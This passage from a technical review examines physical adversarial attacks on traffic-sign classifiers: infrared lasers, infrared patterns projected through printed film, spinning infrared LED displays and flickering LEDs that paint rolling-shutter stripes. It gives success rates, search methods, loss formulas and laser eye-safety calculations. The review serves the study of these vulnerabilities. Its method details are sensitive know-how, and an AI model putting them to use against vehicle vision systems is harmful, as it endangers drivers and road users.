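| Day | GTSRB (German signs) | 85% | 88% | 80.5% |

The study's claim of at least 80.5% success outdoors comes from its lowest result. At 13 kilometres an hour, the car covers 12 metres in about 3.3 seconds, during which a camera taking 30 pictures a second records about 100. An attack that succeeds in 80.5% of them leaves about 20 correct readings of the stop sign, which may be enough for software that remembers signs. The attack on stop signs worked at least as well with the OmniVision camera, causing 99% to 100% of frames to be misread. For speed limit signs, the rate with that camera was 89% to 100%.

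The success rate against the German-trained classifier fell steadily with speed at night but showed no clear trend by day. Safety and space limits kept the researchers from driving faster, so the effect of ordinary road speeds is unknown. At 50 kilometres an hour, the same approach would take less than a second and give the camera only about 26 pictures, with more motion blur. The tests also covered only the recognition software, and no driving system acted on what the camera in the car recorded.

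Nobody has yet compared these results directly with those of another infrared attack. Zimmer and colleagues could not include the laser attack in their comparison because its source code was unavailable.

### Why the attacker cannot choose the wrong label

The search lowers the score of the correct label and accepts whichever other label then scores highest. Zimmer and colleagues argue that laser spots are suited only to untargeted attacks like this because the range of possible patterns is so small. With four numbers to adjust, an attacker can often find a spot that makes another label score higher than "stop", but there may be no spot that makes a particular label, such as "50 km/h", score highest.

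The attacker can try to use the simulation to predict which wrong label the classifier will give. Indoors, with the main camera, the real spot produced the predicted label in 92.5% of cases on average. The predictions were much less reliable outdoors. In the night drives past the speed limit sign, the classifier trained on ARTS misclassified every frame but never gave the predicted label.

The camera also affects the result. Sato and colleagues show an attacked stop sign as recorded by each of their four cameras, and the labels were "yield", "no U-turn", "no entry" and "traffic signals". All four count as successful attacks, but they would not be equally dangerous. A car might still stop if the label is "no entry", but might drive on if it is "yield" and the road looks clear.

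The most common wrong label for speed limit signs in the preliminary study was "stop". Sato and colleagues suggest that the spot and a stop sign may share features that the classifier relies on. A car that acted on this label could brake without warning, so an attacker who only wants to cause a sudden stop may not need a targeted attack.

### The danger to eyes

An infrared laser can injure someone who does not know it is there. The eye focuses near-infrared light onto the retina much as it does visible light. People blink or look away from a bright visible laser within about a quarter of a second, but a beam they cannot see does not trigger this reflex. The study used class 3B lasers, whose direct beam can damage the eye. The researchers worked in closed areas with trained staff, which an attacker beside a public road could not do.

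Sato and colleagues include a calculation of how wide the beam must be to be safe, but it contains errors. For exposures longer than ten seconds, their formula for the maximum safe intensity is

*limit* = 10^(2(*λ* − 0.7)) milliwatts per square centimetre

where *λ* is the wavelength in micrometres. For their main laser, at 0.78 micrometres, this gives 1.45, not the 0.33 they report. They calculate that their example beam is about 175 times their limit where it leaves the laser, which is about 40 times the corrected limit.

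Intensity falls with the square of the beam's width, so this beam would have to be about 6.3 times as wide to be safe. They give a factor of 3.6, which would leave the intensity at about three times the corrected limit. At the sign, however, their beam is 17 centimetres wide and its intensity is well below the limit.

The main danger is therefore close to the laser. If the example beam widens steadily over 3 metres, it becomes safe about a metre from the laser. If it reaches the same width only after 25 metres, it stays above the safety limit for about 8 metres. A longer range is more useful to an attacker, but it also lengthens the part of the beam that is dangerous to passers-by.

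Daylight increases the danger because the attack needs more power. One daytime test used about five times the power of the example and about twice the outdoor maximum from the safety calculation. Sato and colleagues expect that strong sunshine would require a class 4 laser, whose light can be dangerous even when scattered from a surface. Zimmer and colleagues and Kühr and colleagues both mention the danger of lasers when explaining the advantages of their own attacks, which use lamps and LEDs.

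## Infrared patterns projected onto signs through printed film

An attacker can adjust only four parameters of a laser spot, often too few to make a classifier report a particular wrong sign. Zimmer and colleagues instead projected a pattern of small squares, which could make a classifier read a 100 km/h sign as 30 km/h, or a stop sign as a speed limit. Their device works like a slide projector, shining an infrared lamp through a transparent film printed with the pattern.

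Researchers had already projected patterns onto signs in visible light. In favourable lighting, the projector attack in *SLAP* (2020) made detectors miss an object, but anyone nearby could see the projection. People could not see an infrared projection, but the projector would cost tens of thousands of dollars. A printed film can show only one fixed pattern, but it controls the light on hundreds of small areas of the sign at once.

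### A pattern made of shadows

Without the film, the lamp would tint the whole sign in the camera's picture. The printed squares block the infrared, and in their shadows the sign keeps its ordinary colours. The pattern therefore consists of the places that the infrared does not reach. For each pixel,

*x′* = *P* · *x* + (1 − *P*) · IR(*x*)

where *x* is the pixel in ordinary light, IR(*x*) is the same pixel with the lamp on, and *P* is 1 in the shadow of a printed square and 0 elsewhere. Every pixel has one of two possible colours, and the attacker chooses which.

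In most of the tests, the researchers divided the picture of the sign into a grid of 256 squares. Blocking the light to 192 of them generally worked best, which left infrared on about a quarter of the grid. There are about 10^61 ways to choose 192 squares out of 256. Many of these patterns differ only outside the edge of the sign or in details that a classifier ignores, but the choice is still far wider than with a round spot. This extra freedom made the attack more effective. In a simulated test that tried to make speed limit signs read as the lowest limit, the attack succeeded in 92% of cases with 192 squares and in 57% with 16.

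In pictures 32 pixels wide, patterns made of two-by-two-pixel squares succeeded in 88% of cases on average, compared with 83% for single pixels and 76% for four-by-four squares. Single pixels allow more patterns, but this presumably makes a good one harder to find.

The researchers confirmed that the classifier still read the sign correctly when the lamp lit it without a pattern. The misreadings therefore came from the arrangement of the shadows, not from the tint alone.

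### How the lamp changes each colour

To find a pattern by computer, the attacker has to predict how each part of the sign will look under the lamp. Zimmer and colleagues used a simple model:

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c × VIS_r

The letter c stands for one of the three colour channels. In ordinary light, the pixel's value is VIS_c in that channel and VIS_r in the red channel. With the lamp on, its value in channel c is IR_c. The factor ρ_c (rho) sets how strongly the lamp affects the channel. To measure it, the researchers photographed signs with and without the lamp at light levels from 100 to 6000 lux. They fitted a curve for each channel and found that the lamp raised red values the most.

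The table applies the model to three pixels. The values of ρ are invented: 0.6 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for blue.

| Pixel | Ordinary light (red, green, blue) | Added by the lamp | With the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 150, 150, 150 | 90, 30, 45 | 240, 180, 195 |
| Red | 150, 30, 30 | 90, 30, 45 | 240, 60, 75 |
| Blue | 20, 60, 150 | 12, 4, 6 | 32, 64, 156 |

The white pixel turns pink, the red one becomes a brighter red, and the blue one hardly changes. White and red receive the same addition because they have the same red value. Black lettering has a low value in every channel, so it stays black according to the model.

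In effect, the model assumes that paint which reflects red light also reflects near-infrared, and that other paint does not. But the black fabric in Park and Kang's tests reflected infrared strongly, and the model would have predicted almost no change. A blue or black area of a real sign could likewise change more than the simulation predicts.

The factor ρ gets smaller in brighter surroundings, for the same reason that a laser spot gets fainter. If ρ fell to half the values above, the white pixel would become 195, 165, 173, a much paler pink, and the shadows would stand out less from the rest of the sign.

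### Searching for one particular wrong sign

The search measures how far a pattern is from success with a number called the margin loss. For a targeted attack,

*L* = (highest score of any label except the target) − (score of the target)

and for an untargeted attack,

*L* = (score of the correct label) − (highest score of any other label)

In both cases, the attack succeeds when *L* drops below zero. In the earlier example, a stop sign scored 0.65 for "stop", 0.20 for "yield" and 0.10 for "25 mph", so the loss for the target "25 mph" was 0.55. Suppose a pattern changes the scores to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20. An untargeted attack has succeeded, because "yield" beats "stop" and the loss is −0.15. The targeted loss has fallen to 0.25 but is still above zero, so the search keeps the pattern and continues from it.

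The search uses the guided trial and error described earlier, but changes fewer squares as it proceeds. It starts from a random set of squares, and the number it replaces in round *i* is

*k*(*i*) = (*k*/2) × (2/*k*)^(*i*/*Q*), rounded up

where *k* is the number of squares in the pattern and *Q* is the maximum number of rounds. With 192 squares and 1000 rounds, it replaces 96 squares at first, 10 halfway through and one at the end. Large changes are useful early on, when the pattern is no better than chance, but would usually ruin a pattern that almost works.

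For a hiding attack, the loss is the detector's highest score for the sign minus the minimum score at which it reports a detection. For the physical tests, the researchers averaged the loss over many simulated views and allowed up to 2500 queries per pattern, which took about four minutes.

Zimmer and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the classifier's scores through a debugging interface, or could own the same model of car and watch how its dashboard displays an altered sign. But a dashboard normally shows only the chosen label, so an attacker who sees "stop" after every change cannot tell whether the loss has fallen. The method as described would therefore not work from the dashboard alone.

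### Digital results

The researchers first tested the attack on photographs of signs, using the colour model in place of the lamp. They chose three targeted attacks that could be dangerous on the road. The first causes speed limit signs to be classified as the lowest limit, so that a car might brake. The second causes them to be classified as the highest limit, and the third causes a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit. The table gives the success rates against the classifier trained on German signs.

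| Light on the sign | Lowest limit | Highest limit | Stop sign as speed limit | Any wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| 1000 lux | 95.6% | 99.8% | 73.4% | 94.9% |
| 2000 lux | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% |
| 3000 lux | 81.4% | 95.9% | 57.2% | 89.0% |
| 4000 lux | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% | 67.9% |
| 5000 lux | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% | 28.6% |

At 10 lux, the untargeted attack in the last column did slightly worse than two of the targeted ones, but it was tested on signs of every kind. The attacks in the first two columns only turn one speed limit into another, which often means changing the appearance of a single digit.

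Stop signs allow a fairer comparison, which shows that forcing a particular wrong label is much harder than causing any mistake, at least when the real sign and the target sign look very different. In a separate test at 120 lux, the researchers attacked 100 pictures of stop signs, apparently accepting any wrong label, and succeeded every time after an average of 2.4 queries. When they needed a particular speed limit, about a quarter of the attempts failed even in dimmer light of 10 lux, and the average rose to 376 queries.

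Zimmer and colleagues write that the choice of signs has only a minor effect on success, but their results vary a good deal. At 2000 lux, they turned 99% of 70 km/h signs but only 81% of 60 km/h signs into 20 km/h signs. At 1000 lux, they succeeded in 98% of cases starting from a priority road sign and 85% starting from a yield sign.

The classifier trained on American signs was easier to fool. The attack's success rate was at least 96% in all four columns up to 2000 lux, and between 26% and 63% at 5000 lux. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of sign types the classifier has to distinguish.

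Hiding a sign from a detector was easiest of all. It worked every time up to 2000 lux against two detectors, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. At 10 lux it took only three to five queries on average, so a nearly random pattern was often enough. At 5000 lux it worked 85% of the time against YOLOv8 and 56% against Faster R-CNN. YOLOv8's average precision without an attack was only 64.9 out of 100, so part of its weakness may have little to do with infrared.

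### Results on real signs

For the physical tests, the researchers picked one label change for each targeted attack and made ten patterns for it. The lamp stood 2 metres from the sign. The camera was usually 4 metres back and 2 metres to the side, roughly where it would be in a car in the nearest lane, but 7 metres back for the hiding attack. They tested in a basement and a car park, both at about 1000 lux, and then drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away.

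| Aim | Indoors | Outdoors | Moving at 10 km/h | Moving at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Higher speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign as speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| No sign detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first two columns of results count patterns, so 80% means that eight out of ten worked. With so few patterns, the difference between indoors and outdoors could be chance. Another possible explanation is that the pattern is fainter in daylight than under indoor lamps at the same lux. Lux measures only visible light, and the near-infrared in sunlight also falls on the squares that the film shades. In a further outdoor test, seven of ten patterns turned a yield sign into a priority road sign.

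The last two columns count video frames. The highest figure, 99.4%, corresponds to all but one of the 163 frames in a video, so it seems to come from a single drive. The differences between rows are not very reliable either. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, yet at 10 km/h the untargeted attack had a lower success rate than all three targeted attacks. The researchers attribute such fluctuations to small differences in the car's path and to running the tests over several hours.

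At 30 km/h, the camera would record roughly 54 frames, about a third as many as at 10 km/h. If the classifier reported the chosen speed limit in 84.5% of them, about eight frames would remain. If it read "stop" in those frames, software that remembers signs might still stop the car. As in the laser tests, no driving system acted on the readings.

The researchers also tested the stationary camera 4 to 9 metres from the sign and 1.5 to 2.5 metres to the side. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time at most positions, but the success rate of the attack that raises the speed limit dropped to 60% or 70% when the camera was 7 to 9 metres away and only 1.5 metres to the side, where the lamp's reflection on the sign was more prominent. The untargeted attack never fell below 80% at those positions. When the reflection spoils part of the pattern, the classifier can still mislabel the sign, but not necessarily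 with the label the attacker intended.

The lowest result was 50%, at 5 metres back and 2.5 metres to the side. The cause is unclear. Zimmer and colleagues attribute it to a slightly steeper viewing angle and the greater distance, but the angle is about 27 degrees, the same as at the usual position, where all ten patterns worked. All ten also worked from farther away at the same sideways distance.

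The stationary tests were done at short distances. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop, so it should have recognised a stop sign before reaching any of the tested positions. The driving tests cover the earlier part of the approach, but the published rates do not show at what distance the failures occurred.

### Other classifiers and another camera

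The two sign classifiers are small research networks that many earlier studies of attacks also used. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) found networks of this kind significantly easier to fool than general-purpose ones. They used printed changes to the sign instead of infrared, so the finding applies only indirectly here. It also fits the American classifier better than the German one. When they moved a camera towards altered stop signs, the American network gave the attacker's chosen label every time, while the German one did so in less than 5% of cases.

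A larger network seems to offer little protection against an attacker who can query it. Zimmer and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on three larger general-purpose networks trained on the German signs, and it succeeded in about 97% of cases on each, compared with 95% on the small network.

An attacker without access to the car's classifier would have to design the pattern on a different network and hope that it transfers. Across the four networks, patterns designed for one fooled another in 56% to 77% of cases, averaging 67%. Patterns that hid signs transferred better between the two detectors, at about 93% in both directions.

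The researchers conclude that the attacker does not need to interact with the classifier in the vehicle. Their results support this for hiding a sign or causing some mistake, but they tested transfer only for those two aims and, for the classifiers, only at 10 lux. A targeted pattern would have to produce the same wrong label in the second network, which is a stricter requirement. Until someone tests this, choosing which wrong label the classifier gives depends on access to the car's own classifier or a close copy.

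Targeted patterns transferred between cameras. The main test camera was a Raspberry Pi model without an infrared filter. When the researchers switched to an automotive camera with an OnSemi sensor, a model that Sato and colleagues had also used, nine of ten patterns still produced the lower speed limit in an indoor test.

### How 1000 lux compares with daylight

The brightest physical tests were done at about 1000 lux, which is realistic for some outdoor places but far below full daylight. *Ambient light level varies with different locations and environmental conditions* reports a median of 1920 lux on sunny days and 800 on cloudy ones, in outdoor places that included porches and the shade of a tree. The light reaching an upright surface such as a sign also depends greatly on the direction it faces. In *Improving filter recommendations*, a light sensor on the front of a pair of glasses recorded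 a median of 47,700 lux when the wearer faced the sun, 10,700 with the sun behind them and 370 in the shade.

In the digital tests, the success rate for the lowest speed limit fell from 81% to 5% as the ambient light rose from 3000 to 5000 lux. For stop signs at 5000 lux, only 15 of 1200 attempts produced the chosen speed limit. A sign in the open receives about 10,000 lux when it faces away from the sun and nearly 50,000 lux when it faces the sun. With the same lamp, targeted attacks on the German classifier would almost certainly fail in either case.

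The limit on ambient light depends on the lamp. A weaker lamp worked up to 300 lux in the researchers' early tests, and the lamp in their main tests produced clearly visible patterns up to 1100 lux. If the pattern's strength depends on the ratio of infrared to daylight, a sign at 10,700 lux would need about five times as much infrared as one at 2000 lux to look the same to the camera, and a sign in direct sun would need about 24 times as much. Nobody has tested the film at these levels. The good results at 2000 and 3000 lux were digital, and there are no equivalent results on real signs.

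The attack works better in the dark, and headlights do not seem to prevent it. The researchers found no significant effect when they lit the sign with headlights from 4 to 9 metres away. They explain that, to avoid dazzling other drivers, European rules limit the light from headlights to about 22 lux at a height of 2 metres and a distance of 9 metres.

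## A spinning infrared LED display in front of a sign

The printed film that Zimmer and colleagues used can make a classifier misclassify a sign as another of the attacker's choice, but it shows only one pattern. Kühr and colleagues wanted a pattern that the attacker could change and could switch on remotely as a particular car approached, so they put a spinning bar of near-infrared LEDs in front of a traffic sign. A camera without an infrared-cut filter records the bar as a bright disc that covers part of the sign.

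The LEDs face oncoming traffic, so their light reaches the camera directly. The laser spot and the film pattern had to reflect off the sign, so they depended on its paint.

### How a spinning bar becomes a disc

Someone who whirls a glowing stick in the dark sees a ring of light, because the eye merges the light it receives over a short time. This effect, persistence of vision, gives the display its name. A camera merges light in a similar way. Each pixel adds up all the light that arrives during the exposure, so a bar that completes a full turn in that time leaves a full disc in the picture. The condition is

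*t*_exp ≥ 1/*f*_rot

where *t*_exp is the exposure time in seconds and *f*_rot is the number of rotations per second. A bar that completes only a quarter of a turn leaves a quarter of a disc, and the next picture may show a different quarter. A rolling shutter does not change the condition, because all its rows have exposures of the same length.

Lighting the LEDs for only part of each turn produces other shapes. The researchers tested a full disc and a pair of wedges.

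Cameras shorten their exposures in bright scenes, which rules out the attack in bright daylight. For an exposure of 1 millisecond, the display would have to spin 1000 times a second, or 60,000 times a minute. The main test display was 30 centimetres across, and at that speed its tips would move at about 940 metres a second, nearly three times the speed of sound. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) found that a surveillance camera outdoors used exposures of only 200 microseconds on a cloudy day and 32 on a sunny one, which would require 5000 and about 31,000 rotations a second.

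Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, write that a camera on a moving vehicle usually needs an exposure shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. That exposure corresponds to a display speed of more than 500 rotations a second.

Some driving cameras use longer exposures because many LED traffic lights pulse, and a short exposure can fall between two pulses and make a lit signal look dark. TIER IV's guide to its cameras, *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, gives 11 milliseconds as an exposure long enough to catch at least one pulse. At that exposure, the display would need only about 90 rotations a second. A camera like this might record the full disc in daylight if it also had no infrared-cut filter. The disc could still be too faint, because the bar spends only a small part of each turn in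 front of any one point, which makes the disc much dimmer than the LEDs. Kühr and colleagues did not test this case.

### Choosing when and what to show

An attacker could leave the display spinning with its LEDs off and turn them on only for the target car. The attacker could do the same with a steady lamp and a remote switch, but the spinning display could also change its pattern between cars, showing a disc to one and wedges to the next.

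To test the switching, the researchers compared readings with the LEDs on and off while the bar kept spinning in the same place. With the LEDs off, their two main classifiers read every picture of the stop sign and the speed limit sign correctly in the main tests. This also shows that the light caused the errors, not the bar.

While the LEDs are on, every infrared-sensitive camera facing the sign can record them, including one in the car behind the target. The researchers did not try to single out one car in traffic. The attack is also untargeted, so the attacker can choose the vehicle and the moment but not which wrong label results.

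### Finding the sensitive part of a sign

The researchers used a simulation to decide where to put the display. They placed a digital disc or pair of wedges at different positions on a picture of the sign, varied the picture to imitate real conditions, and made a heatmap showing which positions caused the most classifier mistakes.

The researchers made heatmaps for two general-purpose networks trained on German signs, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt small. The networks' sensitive areas were similar on the stop sign, though ConvNeXt's were more concentrated. The areas differed on a 30 km/h sign, so the researchers filmed the display in two positions.

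They also deliberately put the display in a bad position on the stop sign, outside the sensitive areas, where it covered part of the letter S. The table gives the share of frames that each network misread when the display showed a full disc.

| Network | Position | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | chosen by simulation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | deliberately bad | 1.5% | 5.3% | 85.8% | 100% |
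| ConvNeXt small | chosen by simulation | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | deliberately bad | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 63.0% |

Position mattered a lot at 5 and 10 metres, but at 20 metres the misplaced disc still fooled ResNet-50 in every frame. The sign covers fewer pixels at that distance, and glare from the LEDs probably affects more of it. The researchers tried only one bad position, so their results show that a bright infrared disc in front of a sign does not always cause a misreading, but not how precisely an attacker would have to place it.

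### Results with a stationary camera

The camera was a Raspberry Pi model without an infrared-cut filter. The daytime tests took place indoors, so they provide little evidence of how well the attack would work in daylight on a road.

The 30 km/h sign was harder to attack from close up. At 5 metres, the full disc fooled ResNet-50 in 3% of frames and ConvNeXt small in 4%. At 10 metres the rates were 77% and 84%, and at 15 metres both networks misread every frame. At 20 metres, ResNet-50's rate fell to 56%.

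At 5 metres, a smaller disc, 20 centimetres across, worked better than the larger one and fooled the two networks in 98% and 100% of frames. A 10-centimetre disc almost never fooled them at that distance but succeeded every time from 10 metres onwards. It is unclear why the larger disc failed, because size was not the only difference. The researchers calculated new positions for the smaller discs, and the camera darkened the whole picture in response to the larger one.

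For the night tests, the researchers lit the signs with two car headlights, adjusted to meet United Nations headlamp rules. The full disc fooled both networks in every frame at distances of 10 to 20 metres, on both signs. At 5 metres, it fooled them in 73% to 100% of frames. The camera had adjusted to the dark, which made the infrared light more prominent.

The wedges were less reliable at night. In front of the stop sign, they fooled ConvNeXt small in 100% of frames at 5 metres, 53% at 10 and 0.2% at 15. Kühr and colleagues say the shapes were imprecise because the exposure condition was not met. This explanation is puzzling because cameras normally use longer exposures in the dark. The same wedges also fooled the same network in every frame from 10 to 20 metres in front of the speed limit sign.

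The most common wrong label was "no vehicles". In the indoor tests with the largest display, it was the most common in 21 of the 32 combinations of sign, network, shape and distance. The German "no vehicles" sign is a plain white disc with a red border, and a stop sign or speed limit sign with a bright disc over its middle looks rather like it. The attack may therefore work partly by hiding the lettering.

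### Ten more networks

The researchers ran the same recordings through ten more networks, bringing the total to 12. Five were trained on German signs. The other five were trained on everyday objects, and the researchers tested these networks only on the stop sign.

With the full disc in front of the stop sign, eight of the ten models misread no frames at 5 metres. At 20 metres, eight of the ten misread every frame. One of those eight, a version of ResNet-50 trained on everyday objects, also made mistakes at 15 and 20 metres with the LEDs off, so its score overstates the effect of the attack.

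The detector Faster R-CNN detected the stop sign behind a full disc at every distance, but with the wedges it failed in every frame at 20 metres. Another version of Faster R-CNN had failed at every distance in Sato and colleagues' laser tests, so the resistance to the full disc does not seem to come from the detector's design itself.

The results differed for the speed limit sign. At 5 metres, the two networks used in the simulation misread only 3% and 4% of frames, while four of the five additional networks misread at least 98%. A position that worked well in the simulation was evidently not always the best one for a real camera close to the sign.

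At most road speeds, a car that first reads a stop sign correctly at 5 metres cannot stop in time. But a speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so a car that reads the limit 5 metres before the sign loses very little. The researchers tested no distances between 5 and 10 metres, so their results do not show where on the approach the readings became correct.

### Five passes in a car park

In the moving test, the researchers attached a portable display, 15 centimetres across, to the 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park. They drove towards it five times from 30 metres away, at no more than 10 km/h. The table shows the share of frames misread by each of the seven networks trained on German signs.

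| Network | Lowest pass | Highest pass | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt base | 23% | 60% | 39% |
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 64% | 45% |
| VGG-16 | 59% | 75% | 67% |
| ResNet-152 | 72% | 93% | 82% |
| ConvNeXt small | 79% | 86% | 82% |
| ViT-32 | 73% | 95% | 84% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 74% | 98% | 84% |

The stationary tests predicted these results poorly. With the same portable display showing a full disc and the camera standing still, ConvNeXt base and ResNet-152 had identical rates of 0% at 5 and 10 metres and 100% at 15 and 20 metres. In the moving test, ResNet-152 misread about twice as many frames as ConvNeXt base.

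Even in the most successful pass, the sign was read correctly in about 2% of frames. That could be enough to defeat the attack in a car that remembers signs. When *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* took such memory into account, some attacks that had hidden signs in roughly 50% to 90% of cases succeeded in at most 6.6%. The display might still cause trouble by adding a false "no vehicles" sign to the car's memory alongside the real limit. It is unknown how the car would respond to both.

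### A visible device and an untested car

People can see the device, though not its infrared light. The largest version stood on a tripod in front of the sign, and the portable one was fixed to the sign itself. Kühr and colleagues point out that a fast-spinning bar looks almost transparent, like the blades of a fan. However, the hub and the mounting do not blur, and the researchers did not test whether passers-by or drivers noticed them. A smaller display is less conspicuous, but the 10-centimetre version did not fool either of the main networks at close range.

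The researchers also built a display with visible coloured LEDs, because an infrared-cut filter removed the infrared display from the picture entirely. Blue, cyan and magenta discs in front of a stop sign caused a misreading in every frame at all four distances. Red, green and yellow discs never caused a misreading at 5 metres. Drivers can see these colours, so the visible display is much less covert than the infrared one.

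The tests measured only the networks' labels, not whether a car would brake or accelerate in response. Transfer between research networks is also weak evidence about commercial systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* describes 30 tests of printed-sticker attacks on four production car models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the tests, although the original studies had reported that such attacks transferred to other networks 51.6% of the time on average. In the other two tests, the attacks succeeded every time. A production car may therefore be vulnerable to the spinning display, but the display's success against 12 research networks does not establish that.

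## Flickering LED light that paints stripes on signs

An infrared-cut filter stops all the infrared attacks described so far, but it lets visible light through. Researchers have lit objects with visible light from an LED that changes brightness and colour too fast for people to see. A camera's rolling shutter turns these changes into coloured stripes that appear only in the image. In the most advanced tests, a classifier labelled a stop sign as a priority road sign while a car drove towards the sign.

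Such stripes also appear without an attacker. Electronic message boards at roadworks drive their LEDs in pulses. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports that a car's camera often recorded only parts of the text because the pulses were not synchronized with its rolling shutter. Combining successive frames did not reliably recover the missing parts.

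### From flicker to stripes

The row readout time, *t*_row, is the delay between the start of one row's exposure and the start of the next. The exposure time, *t*_exp, is how long each row collects light. The flicker period, *T*, is how long the lamp takes to complete one cycle, so a lamp that flickers *f* times a second has *T* = 1/*f*.

During one flicker period, the camera starts exposing *T*/*t*_row rows. The stripes therefore repeat every

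*N* = *T*/*t*_row = 1/(*f* × *t*_row) rows.

A camera that reads one row every 30 microseconds captures about 33 rows during each cycle of a lamp flickering 1000 times a second. If the lamp is on half the time, about 17 of those rows are bright and the rest are dark.

Torres Zafra, Betancourt Perlaza and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Characterization of Optical Camera Communication with Commercial Cameras*, used this formula in reverse to measure a webcam's row readout time. They filmed a lamp flickering 1200 times a second. The stripes were about 24 rows apart, which gave a readout time of 34.38 microseconds per row. The result was the same at 30 and 60 frames a second, so the frame rate alone does not determine the height of the stripes.

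The stripes have soft edges because, as *Performance Analysis of Visible Light Communication Using CMOS Sensors* explains, some rows are partway through their exposure whenever the lamp switches and collect its light for only part of that time. With an exposure of 250 microseconds, the 33 rows in the example include roughly eight that are bright, eight that fade, eight that are dark and eight that brighten.

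A longer exposure also weakens the stripes, because each row records the average light over its exposure. Dong, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Optical Camera-Based Integrated Sensing and Communication for V2X Applications*, derive the loss for a lamp whose brightness rises and falls in a smooth wave. The share of the lamp's contrast that remains in the picture is

*C* = |sin(π *f* *t*_exp)| / (π *f* *t*_exp)

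For a lamp that flickers 1000 times a second, this gives:

| Exposure | Flicker periods per exposure | Contrast that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 milliseconds | ¼ | 90% |
| 0.5 milliseconds | ½ | 64% |
| 1 millisecond | 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 milliseconds | 1½ | 21% |
| 2 milliseconds | 2 | 0% |

The stripes vanish when the exposure time is a whole number of flicker periods. Each row then collects light over complete cycles, so it receives the same amount no matter when in the cycle it starts. This holds for any regular flicker, including light that switches sharply on and off.

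### Why the stripes drift

The next frame usually starts at a different point in the lamp's cycle. At 30 frames a second, the lamp in the example completes 33⅓ cycles between the start of one frame and the next. The extra third of a cycle moves the stripes up by a third of 33 rows, or about 11 rows per frame.

The stripes stay still only if the lamp completes almost exactly a whole number of cycles per frame. A lamp that flickers 990 times a second completes exactly 33 cycles per frame at 30 frames a second. But the webcam that Torres Zafra and colleagues tested took 29.87 frames a second in one of its modes. At that rate, the stripes would drift by about 5 rows per frame and move through a full cycle in about a quarter of a second.

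Drifting stripes make a classifier's output unstable because the result depends on where they fall on the sign. A stripe that covers the lettering in one frame may cover only the border in the next. The software might then classify the sign as "stop", "no entry" and "stop" again within a second, and a car could treat such changes as a fault and hand control back to the driver.

### Objects lit by a coloured LED

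Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, were the first to use this effect to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They lit objects with coloured LEDs and calculated each pixel as

*I* = *I*_amb + *I*_sig × *g*(*y* + *δ*)

Here *I*_amb is the pixel's value in the surrounding light alone, and *I*_sig is what the LED adds at full strength for the whole exposure. The function *g*, between 0 and 1, is the LED's average strength while row *y* collects light. The offset *δ* is the number of rows the pattern is shifted in that picture.

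Suppose a pixel has a red value of 80 in room light and 160 with the red LED fully on, so *I*_sig is 80. If the LED is on for a quarter of a row's exposure, the value in that row becomes 100. The model applies to red, green and blue separately, so the attacker can tint each row differently but cannot vary the light along a row. Cameras adjust brightness with a curve, so the researchers reversed it before adding the light and then reapplied it.

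The attacker can get both images by photographing the object with the LED off and then fully on, and subtracting the first photo from the second. The researchers simulated the stripes from these images and used the network's internals to find the signal that raised the score of the chosen wrong label the most.

The researchers could not know when the camera would start a picture, so they made the signal repeat in the time the camera takes to capture one. Every picture then contains the whole pattern, but stripes pushed off one edge reappear at the other. Because the stripes still drift, the researchers searched for a pattern that produces the same wrong label wherever the stripes fall. In each round of the search, they picked a random timing offset along with random changes in viewpoint and lighting, which applies expectation over transformation to timing.

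Few patterns can do that for an arbitrary label. The researchers first ran a short untargeted search to see which unrelated labels scored highest, then targeted those. Even among these easier targets, the simulated success rates varied widely. A coffee mug was classified as "perfume" in 99% of cases and as "pill bottle" in 23%, while a street sign was classified as "park bench" in 99% and as "bubble" in 26%.

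In physical tests with a phone camera, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 pictures taken from various positions at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. At 1/750 of a second, it did so in 72% of 194 pictures. In a separate test, the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

Surrounding light was harder to handle because the search found no single signal that worked across a wide range of light levels. The researchers instead prepared several signals and proposed switching between them. They expect the attack to suit dim or controlled indoor light, where an attacker could, for example, use a hacked smart bulb near a home camera.

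In simulation, the attack was stable as long as the object filled more than 10% of the picture. A traffic sign usually fills much less than that, but a two-stage system crops the picture to the sign. An attacker still has to make the stripes work in frame after frame as the car moves.

### Holding the stripes still on a traffic sign

In 2024, Guo and colleagues published GhostStripe, an attack designed to solve this problem. It uses an LED lamp next to a traffic sign to light the sign's surface. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper, adds further tests.

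The researchers had to stop the stripes from drifting and keep them aligned with the sign, which grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches. Given the dimensions of their main test camera, a sign 75 centimetres tall covers about 100 rows at 30 metres and 300 at 10 metres. It also moves towards the top of the picture, which the camera reads first. The lamp therefore has to start the pattern earlier in each frame and stretch it over more rows.

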